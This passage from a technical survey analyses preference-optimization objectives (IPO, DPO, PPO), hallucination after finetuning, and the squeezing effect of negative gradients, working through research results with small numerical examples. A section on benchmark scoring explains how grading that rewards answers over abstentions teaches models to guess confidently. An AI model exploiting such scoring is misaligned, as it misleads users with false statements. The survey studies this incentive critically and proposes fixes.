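IPO sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this exaggerates slight preferences and weakens the learning signal from clear ones. The criticism applies to pairs that are compared only once. If people compare the same two answers many times and disagree, averaging the squared errors shrinks the target. With β = 1, it falls from 0.5 for a unanimous preference to 0.3 for an 80% one.

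A zero loss also doesn't guarantee that the model ranks the answers correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss and still leave the rejected answer more likely, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is 2 higher than in the reference model. If the rejected answer started 30 times as likely as the preferred one, it is still about four times as likely at zero loss.

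IPO also allows both answers' probabilities to fall together. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities near the reference ratio, but doesn't do the same for either probability on its own. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss if the comparisons cover only two of three answers, and their uniqueness theorem requires the comparisons to cover every answer that the reference model can give.

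### Answers outside the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) examines where the leftover probability can go by comparing DPO with RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It proves that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO has additional solutions. The proof that these additional solutions exist uses three answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first answer beats the second. A policy that gives the answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss. PPO would never produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference model rules out.

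The counterexample depends on that zero. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every answer some probability, as a softmax does. Under that assumption, the proof by Xu and colleagues also works in reverse. Any policy that minimizes the DPO loss implies a reward function that fits the comparisons equally well, and the same policy would be optimal for PPO with that reward, so the objectives alone don't make PPO safer. For example, if the reference probabilities were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and β were 0.1, a reward model that overrated the third answer by only 0.54 relative to the first would make the third answer nine times as likely as the first under the best policy.

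PPO may still be safer in practice. A reward model may generalize sensibly to answers outside the comparison data, and PPO applies the penalty to answers sampled from the current model, including ones that no one has compared. Xu and colleagues ran a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some answers outside the data too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

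Their experiments with language models are harder to interpret. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time after DPO on a dataset of safety comparisons. Supervised finetuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated answers raised it to 99.9%. These gains fit the view that DPO does badly when the model's own answers differ from those in the data. But each change also replaced the reference model, which is part of the DPO loss, so the gains could come from a better starting point, a better objective, or both.

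After DPO, a 34-billion-parameter model solved no programming-competition problems and often wrote meaningless code. It solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised finetuning alone and 22.4% after PPO. With iterative DPO it solved only 3.2%, so a mismatch between the model's answers and the data is probably not the whole cause of DPO's poor results.

The comparisons of DPO with PPO are better evidence that methods with the same optimum can produce different results. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and measured reward against KL divergence over 22 runs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it. Xu and colleagues found that a better-tuned PPO outperformed DPO. On introductory programming problems, they raised PPO's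 score from 18.0% to 42.3% by normalizing the reward signal within PPO and using larger batches, which changed neither the objective's reward nor its KL penalty.

### What the optimum can guarantee

Optimum analysis is useful because its conclusions don't depend on such details. Unlike the influence decomposition, the formula for π\* holds for any optimizer that gets close enough to the maximum. Optimum analysis can also reveal a fault in an objective before anyone trains a model on it. For example, the grading scheme described earlier makes guessing the best strategy, so we can predict that a model trained with it will learn to guess. Researchers have used the same reasoning to explain hallucination.

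Wills and colleagues apply a standard result on classification losses to DPO and show that a policy with nearly optimal loss also has nearly optimal accuracy. They measure accuracy as how often the policy has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, compared with the reference model. If a policy's average loss (computed with natural logarithms and over the whole population of comparisons) exceeds the lowest possible loss by ε, its accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best achievable. An excess of 0.005 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The bound holds however the policy was found, but it concerns only relative probabilities. Policy 2 in the earlier table gets its comparison right, and Wills and colleagues warn that both answers may lose probability while their ratio improves.

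Analyzing the best solution also suggests specific fixes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that if every answer in the data is sometimes preferred, the best DPO policy gives each of them a nonzero probability. Collecting more comparisons for each pair and keeping the disagreements should therefore prevent the extreme solutions that unanimous data allow. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) instead changes the loss so that a best solution always exists. Its proof shows that as the probabilities of answers approach zero, the regularizing term rises faster than the rest of the loss can fall.

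Guarantees of a unique solution are much harder to apply to language models, because they require data on every possible answer. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in only two of the countless possible answers. The DPO loss does not determine the combined probability of those two answers, so that probability depends on the starting model and the updates.

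## Hallucination after supervised finetuning

Models can state more false facts after supervised finetuning, even though most of the training answers are correct and there are no rejected answers to create the kind of gap that causes trouble in DPO. A hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement, can be either a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right or an invented answer to a question it could never answer. Most finetuning experiments measure the first kind, while the best-known theory is about the second.

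### What learning new facts does to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, finetuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first had to find out which answers the model already knew. They put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

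- **HighlyKnown** (24%): the most likely answer was right every time.
- **MaybeKnown** (23%): the most likely answer was right some of the time.
- **WeaklyKnown** (17%): only random samples were ever right.
- **Unknown** (36%): none of the 170 answers was right.

The experiment used training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. Training ran for 50 epochs, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

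The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts in the training set but few of the Unknown ones. At that point the Unknown facts had done almost no harm, since removing them from the training set gave nearly the same test accuracy. After 50 epochs they were harmful, and more so the larger their share. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the pattern with a linear regression:

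accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of Unknown facts learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, so if half of the set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points between the best stopping point and epoch 50, from 43.0% to 38.8%, but this isn't independent confirmation because the regression used the same runs.

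Training on a single group of facts makes the damage easier to see.

| Facts in the training set | HighlyKnown questions, best stopping point | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
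| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model failed almost half of the questions it had previously always answered correctly. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results overall, perhaps because it strengthens the model's recall of facts that it recalls unreliably.

Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of questions absent from the training set, though by less. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. They tested only one model, and only on short answers.

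In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found the same pattern. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. There was no such fall without the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept its accuracy at 93%, so seeing unknown facts does little harm unless the model learns them.

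The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After the model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any run, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. A developer who tested the model only before and after finetuning would have missed most of the loss.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave them control over every fact. As soon as a model learned facts about particular people, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. When they then finetuned it on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into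 the finetuning data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

Early stopping would have worked poorly in that experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that the models of Gekhman and Kaplan gained accuracy in their first epochs by learning the question format. The biography models had already learned their format, so they could not improve this way.

Learning a single text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,320 passages, each containing one of 12 keywords. They inserted one passage at a time into otherwise normal training. After learning a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model gave vermilion as a colour of polluted water. They call this effect priming, and measure it by how many times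 more likely the keyword becomes in other contexts on the same theme. Priming was much weaker across themes, such as when a colour word could appear in a sentence about jobs.

A keyword's probability in its passage before training predicted how much priming it would cause. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused a good deal of priming, while more likely ones caused very little. Three presentations of a passage, 20 batches apart, were enough for this pattern to appear.

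### Following the probabilities during training

Ren and Sutherland looked for the cause in the finetuning process. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. At this stage they trained only on the preferred answers. Every 25 updates, or 100 examples, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts.

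| Answer they measured | Its probability during finetuning |
|---|---|
| The training answer | Rises throughout |
| Rephrasings of it, the rejected answer, a preferred answer from the test set, a random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The training answer with its words scrambled, or random words | Falls throughout |
| The training answer to a different question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

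They explain the curves with the influence decomposition. Learning the training answer also raises the probability of similar answers, such as rephrasings, because the similarity term K between them is fairly large. As the model learns the training answer, the error G shrinks and this effect weakens. Meanwhile, the training answer keeps taking probability from all the others, so the probability of similar answers eventually falls. In their account, scrambled text gets no such initial increase.

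This explanation is incomplete, because the pull and the loss of probability both come from G. A smaller G would slow both but couldn't by itself turn a rise into a fall, so K or the direction of the errors must change too. Perhaps the model first learns what the training answers have in common, such as tone and format, which also makes the rephrasings more likely. It then has to learn exact wording, which takes probability away from the rephrasings. If the training answer begins with "Canberra" and a rephrasing with "The capital", "Canberra" can become more likely as the first word only if other first words, including "The", become less likely.

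Ren and Sutherland suggest that finetuning might lead a model to answer one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. Suppose the training set has a question about Australia's capital and another about the boiling point of water. The model trains on the boiling-point answer after its own question, but never as a reply to the Australia question. After the first few words of the answer, the preceding text is much the same in both cases, so K is probably large. During finetuning, the probability of such a mismatched training answer kept rising. A general improvement in style can't explain this, because the probability of a preferred answer from the test set, which the model never trained on, rose and then fell.

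The explanation remains hypothetical because the experiments measured the probabilities of given texts and didn't count false answers in the model's own output. The figures are also averages over whole answers, so much of the rise could come from later words, after several words of the wrong answer are already in place. Such a rise would hardly matter if the model never began that answer.

The vermilion experiment comes closer to showing the effect in use, since the model produced the borrowed word itself. However, the influence decomposition only partly explains the threshold at 0.001. The keyword's entry in G is its probability minus 1, which is −0.999 for a probability of 0.001 and −0.9 for a probability of 0.1, so the initial push is almost equally strong in both cases. The less likely keyword has further to rise, since reaching a probability of 0.9 takes a logit increase of about 9.1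 relative to the others from 0.001, but about 4.4 from 0.1.

That explanation seems incomplete, because it predicts that priming grows in step with memorization of the passage. Sun and colleagues found this in PaLM 2 over the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand the mechanism. They do have good evidence that priming depends on how surprising the keyword is. When they rewrote the passages that caused the most priming to lead up to the keyword gradually, priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates cut priming in PaLM 2 by 96% and left memorization largely intact.

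Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of similarity more directly. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of an assembled name with identifier tokens. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind.

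| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real city names before finetuning | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

When the model was trained on a million new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points with name-like places and by at most 4 with identifiers, although it learned all the new facts in both cases. A lack of storage space, or a habit of answering without knowledge, should have caused similar losses with both kinds of name. The difference is therefore evidence against the habit proposed by Gekhman and colleagues, at least as an explanation of lost facts.

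Kaplan and colleagues measured the similarity between names before finetuning, as the cosine between the model's internal representations of them, so the test also avoids the circularity that can weaken explanations based on K. Their formula for how a new fact affects an old one multiplies a term for the answer by the overlap between the two names. The influence decomposition has the same form when only the last layer is trained.

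The theory still doesn't fit all of their results. It predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old fact. If the similarities in the table are used as the overlap, this product is about 40 times larger for a million identifiers than for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. The raw similarities may include a large component that all names share and that doesn't cause forgetting. They would then rank the four kinds of name correctly without measuring the overlap that does cause it.

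### Why the best solution may be to guess

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a very different explanation, which applies to pretraining and doesn't involve individual updates. Suppose a corpus contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, 20 of them about people whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A model that imitates the source well must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It can't work out their birthdays from anything else it learned, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

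Here "imitates well" means the model is calibrated, so a set of statements to which it gives a total probability of 20% makes up about 20% of real text. The argument applies only to facts that follow no pattern. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the error term in the general version grows with the size of the corpus until the bound rules nothing out, unless one adds an assumption about how the probabilities of facts are distributed.

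Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognizing them. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They test it on an equal mix of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones. The model's rate of false statements then satisfies

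error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the failure of calibration as the difference between the model's total probability for the accepted statements and their real share.

For example, one person's unknown birthday could be any of 365 dates, so one possible statement is valid and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. It accepts no statements, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 0.997.

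A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model is badly calibrated as an imitation of the training text, so its δ is large. Finetuning can also move a model away from imitation and towards admitting ignorance, so the bound doesn't show that a finetuned model must hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails to happen because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests would leave the incentive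 to guess in place.

A model that declines questions to avoid errors also withholds some correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining questions, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Developers who want to keep those answers have a reason to accept some guessing.

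Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this kind of reasoning to finetuning. If a model can't learn the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common for those questions. They call this a "blind guess" and propose that the model falls back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar. Suppose the correct choice on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions is B half the time and C the other half. Spreading the probability evenly over all four letters gives a loss of ln 4 (1.39), whereas splitting it evenly between B and C gives ln 2 (0.69).

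A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters behaved this way. As the test questions became less familiar, its answers moved towards an even split between B and C, or among all four letters when the unfamiliar training answers were evenly spread. For open questions, Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that answer mainly to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead relabelled the same number of random questions, its refusals no longer depended on familiarity.

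They also ran a reinforcement learning experiment that in effect tests the argument about grading. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but tended to decline when declining scored 0.

The blind guess is the best solution only for a model that can't learn the individual answers. Gekhman's model had learned them by epoch 50, so whether a model meets this condition depends on how long it has trained.

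### Telling the explanations apart

In Gekhman's experiment, most wrong answers had little to do with overtraining. When half the training questions were Unknown, the model got 57.0% of the test questions wrong at the best stopping point and 61.2% wrong after 50 epochs, so stopping early reduced errors by only about four points. Gekhman and colleagues also trained a version with "I don't know" as the answer to every Unknown training question. At its best stopping point, this version got 36.3% of the test questions right, got 22.4% wrong and declined 41.3%, so 61.8% of the answers it gave were right. Its 36.3% was almost seven points below the first model's score at its best stopping point.

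Relabelling thus reduced false answers far more than early stopping did, as expected if most of them come from training a model always to answer. Always answering isn't necessarily a side effect of finetuning, since the pretrained model also gave wrong answers to Unknown questions. The extra four points are a side effect, but rewarded guessing explains them poorly, because guessing when unsure doesn't explain why a model would get Milan wrong when it used to get it right.

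Kaplan and colleagues provide evidence that a model can fit new facts almost perfectly without much forgetting, but that ordinary finetuning doesn't find such solutions. Early stopping alone couldn't show this. The model lost old facts as it approached a perfect fit to the training data, which left open whether the training path was responsible or every such fit requires forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions near those of a copy saved after one epoch on known facts. The model still learned the new facts to within 1.5 points of the usual accuracy, but the drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2.

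A penalty on changes to the parameters worked much worse. When it was weak enough for the model to learn the invented places, forgetting stayed near 10 points, about the same as with no penalty. So fitting the new data with the smallest change protects old facts only if the change is measured in the model's predictions, and plain gradient descent has no built-in bias toward keeping that change small.

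The order of the data seems to matter too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduces hallucination. Showing that the timing is responsible would require a comparison with adding the same facts early.

A sharper experiment would combine the designs of Kaplan and Kang. It would start from a model that already declines some questions and teach it about new places with either realistic names or random identifiers. For each kind of name, one version of the model would learn made-up answers and another would learn to say "I don't know". The researchers would then count the facts each version lost separately from its guesses on questions the model could never answer. If similarity causes the lost facts, their number should depend mainly on the kind of name. If the training answers teach the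 model whether to guess, the number of guesses should depend mainly on those answers, even when the names are random identifiers. Kaplan's test couldn't detect a growing tendency to guess, because it only used questions whose answers the model had known well.

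## What happens when training lowers the probability of an answer

Supervised finetuning lowers the probability of an answer only as a by-product of raising that of another. DPO, unlearning and much of reinforcement learning also use negative gradients, which are updates that lower the probability of a given answer. In the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland identified, the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely rather than spreading over all the remaining answers. The other answers may lose probability to it as well.

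### One step on four tokens

The simplest negative gradient is gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss, which is ordinary training with the sign of the learning rate reversed. One step against token i changes the logits by

Δz = η(p − eᵢ)

where p is the model's current prediction and eᵢ is 1 for token i and 0 for every other token. The logit of token i falls by η(1 − pᵢ). Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's present probability. Ren and Sutherland derive this for a network in which only the last layer trains, so η here stands for the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden feature vector.

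Suppose the learning rate η is 1, four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and the update lowers the probability of the last one. The logits change by +0.80, +0.15, +0.04 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.780, 0.174, 0.042 and 0.004, which add up to 2.000. Dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities of 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002.

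The second token's probability fell by 42%, even though it was not penalized and its logit rose. The penalized token had very little probability to begin with, so it lost only 0.008, while the first token gained 0.090. Over 90% of that gain therefore came from the two tokens in between.

Ren explains this by the sum in the softmax's denominator. A token's probability falls if its own logit falls or if the sum grows, and the sum grows fastest when the most likely token's logit rises. Adding 0.1 to the first token's logit would increase the sum by 8.4%, compared with only 0.1% for the last token. In the example, the penalized token became 5.4 times less likely, a factor of 2.7 from its lower logit and a factor of 2 from the larger sum. The larger sum also reduced the probabilities of the second and third tokens.

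The objective does not require this, because the loss depends only on the penalized token's probability, not on how the other three share the rest. If a developer instead maximized reward with a KL penalty and gave those three tokens equal rewards, the best policy would keep their probabilities in the original proportions. Gradient ascent, by contrast, raised the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's from 5.3 to 10.2. The squeezing effect therefore clearly needs a path explanation.

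### Which tokens lose probability

The outcome depends heavily on which token the update penalizes.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| After penalizing token 4 | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| After penalizing token 2 | 0.939 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| After penalizing token 1 | 0.743 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 |

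Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalized token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. This is because only the penalized token's logit falls, and the most likely other token's logit rises the most. They also prove that when the distribution is flat, the other tokens share the freed probability evenly. If four tokens start at 0.25 each, the same step lowers the penalized token to 0.109 and raises the others to 0.297 each.

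For the remaining tokens they describe trends, which they don't claim as guarantees. More of these tokens lose probability, and they lose more of it, when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalized output is less likely. The influence decomposition makes both trends precise for small steps. The average logit change, weighted by p, is η(Σₖ pₖ² − pᵢ), so an unpenalized token j gains probability only if

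pⱼ > Σₖ pₖ² − pᵢ

The sum of squares measures how peaked the distribution is. It is 0.25 for four equally likely tokens, 0.664 in the example, and close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability. Penalizing token 4 sets the threshold at 0.654, so only token 1 exceeds it and gains probability. Penalizing token 1 makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains. Larger steps raise the threshold, which reaches 0.693 when token 4 is penalized with η at 1.

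The formula also shows that the second trend soon levels off, because once pᵢ is small, making it smaller hardly changes the threshold. Token 3 lost 45% of its probability when the update penalized token 2 and 48% when it penalized token 4, although token 4 was 15 times less likely than token 2. It matters much more whether the penalized token is the dominant one.

Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 classes, random features and a learning rate of 0.5. When all classes started with a probability near 0.02, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. Penalizing class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalizing a class with a probability of about 0.00001 greatly increased class 11's probability and lowered that of every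 other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

The effect was more pronounced with 1,000 classes. Ren and Sutherland infer that it should matter for language models even at small learning rates, because vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens. This inference is weak because they suspect that a larger effective learning rate caused the stronger effect, and because vocabulary size affects the threshold only through how peaked the distribution is.

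### Why finetuning meets the conditions

Pretrained language models usually make peaked predictions, because only a few tokens make sense at a given point in a text. Supervised finetuning tends to make them more peaked. It also eventually lowers the probability of rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland cite this effect to explain why probabilities fell faster in their later DPO runs when supervised finetuning had lasted longer. Off-policy rejected answers tend to be unlikely from the start.

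An answer can have a low probability even when each of its tokens is fairly likely. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an answer with a probability of about one in a million. Each penalized token in such an answer may well be the most likely one at its position, and a negative gradient would then flatten the prediction. Squeezing should be worst at the few positions where the answer differs from what the model would have written.

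Repeated updates make the effect worse. In ordinary training, the updates shrink as the model learns the answer, because their size is proportional to 1 minus the target's probability. In gradient ascent, that factor grows towards 1 as the penalized token's probability approaches 0. The next table shows what happens when the update against token 4 is repeated.

| Steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
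|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

Token 2 loses 42% of its probability in the first step, 52% in the second and 58% in the third. More than half of the total drop comes after the penalized token's probability has fallen below 0.002, when penalizing it further has little benefit.

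DPO partly limits its updates by multiplying them by β(1 − σ(β × gap)), which shrinks as the model separates the two answers. But when β is 0.1, a hundredfold increase in the ratio of preferred to rejected probability reduces this factor by less than a quarter. The gap also measures change from the reference model, so an answer that was already very unlikely there still gets a full-strength update at the start of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* calls such answers "easy negatives" and argues that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress their gradients.

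Some reinforcement learning analyses consider a gentler update, which lowers the penalized token's probability directly instead of its logarithm. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that each other token's logit then rises in proportion to its own probability times the penalized token's, so the increases are nearly zero when the penalized token is unlikely. In the four-token example, one step against token 4 would make token 2 lose about 0.5% of its probability instead of 42%. *Beyond the Sampled Token* proves that the most likely alternative still gets the largest logit increase.

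Many algorithms cancel the extra factor pᵢ by dividing by the token's probability at the time of sampling. Ren shows this for GRPO, a method that scores groups of sampled answers against each other. A rare token then gets the full update when the model samples it, which seldom happens. If training penalized every sampled token equally, the average logit change would be zero, because the average of eᵢ over samples from p is p.

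Real training penalizes only the wrong answers, so the updates don't cancel. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that negative feedback therefore makes the model collapse irreversibly onto its dominant line of reasoning. That can happen when the errors are in less likely tokens. If the dominant token is the error, penalizing it spreads probability to the alternatives, as in the last row of the first table.

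A natural countermeasure is to reward entropy, which favours more evenly spread predictions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* argues that this lowers the probability of correct tokens because they are too probable, and can raise that of implausible ones just because they are unlikely.

### Adding a preferred answer

Preference training combines each negative gradient with a positive one. If the preferred and rejected tokens compete for the same position after the same text, and each token has its own logit, the two updates add up to

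η(e₊ − p) + η(p − e₋) = η(e₊ − e₋)

The terms in p cancel, which removes the squeezing effect. As in the earlier DPO example with separate logits, the preferred answer can only gain probability. Training on a preference for token 2 over token 4 in the running example changes the probabilities to 0.639, 0.326, 0.032 and 0.003. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limitation, which *Unintentional Unalignment* also points out, and leave the interaction of the two updates to future work.

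If a preferred token becomes less likely, the cause must be an update at another position or a parameter that several tokens share. Ren illustrates the effect of different positions with two answers that begin "I think" and "I don't believe". Up to and including the first word that differs, the model predicts both answers from the same preceding text, so the terms in p cancel. After that, the preceding texts differ and the terms no longer cancel completely.

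A small calculation shows how this can hurt the preferred answer. Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, and training prefers A at one position and rejects C at another. The hidden vectors at the two positions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8, and η is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the rejected answer's position | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Prediction at the preferred answer's position | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
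| Logit change there from the positive gradient | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Logit change there from the negative gradient | +0.04 | +0.75 | −0.79 |
| Prediction there after the step | 0.853 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

The probability of the preferred token, A, falls from 0.90 to 0.853. Because A was already likely, its own positive gradient raises it only weakly, while the negative gradient strongly raises B. B was unlikely at this position, but it gains probability because it is the most likely token at the other position. With an overlap of 0.1, A would have risen to 0.910. A single pair can have this effect only if the two positions have similar hidden vectors but different predictions. Weaker influences could still add up over a large dataset, which is how Ren explains why preferred answers become less likely in DPO.

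Because tokens share parameters, training a model to prefer one token to another can lower the preferred token's logit, even at a single position. The network computes each logit by multiplying the hidden vector by that token's vector, and training changes the hidden vector too. A preference update moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the token vectors are single numbers, 2 for "hot", 1 for "warm" and −1 for "cold". Training the model to prefer "warm" to "hot" moves the hidden value in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If it moves by 1, the logits change by −2 for "hot", −1 for "warm" and +1 for "cold".

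Training also adjusts the tokens' vectors, which favours "warm", so the result depends on which change is larger. *Unintentional Unalignment* measured such falls in probability with one prompt and one-token answers. The squeezing effect can't explain those cases because the terms in p cancel.

### Many updates in opposite directions

Ren argues that over a long training run, positive gradients spread probability across many tokens, while negative gradients concentrate it on one. For example, a prompt such as "My favorite video game is" has many good continuations. Positive gradients on different titles each raise a different token, and together they flatten the prediction. Negative gradients on different tokens mostly raise the same token, the one the model already rates most likely, so their effects add up.

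If p is the model's predicted probability for each token, q is the share of updates that target it, and η is the learning rate, the average positive update changes the logits by η(q − p) and the average negative update by η(p − q). Positive updates therefore move the prediction towards q on average, while negative updates move it away. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, each is the target equally often, and η is 1. One average positive step lowers the first token's probability to 0.353, while one average negative step raises it to 0.449. Positive updates flatten the prediction here because their targets vary. If they all had the same target, the prediction would become more peaked.

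Ren tested the idea on a model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 and fixed random features. He drew the training sequences at random, with every token equally likely. Training with only positive updates flattened the model's predictions. Training with both positive and negative updates, at equal strength and on sequences of equal length, made the predictions more peaked, although the favoured token sometimes changed during training.

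He concludes that pairing doesn't remove the squeezing effect, but the experiment supports this less firmly than it seems. An optimum explanation would also account for the flattening, since a uniform prediction is the best fit to uniformly random tokens. In the paired run, the positive and negative targets came from the same distribution, so their average effects cancel. Even without squeezing, chance differences between the sequences would still move the logits apart and sharpen the predictions. Repeating the experiment with both targets after the same preceding token would separate the two causes, because squeezing cancels there but the chance differences remain.

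## Preference and reinforcement training that makes good answers less likely

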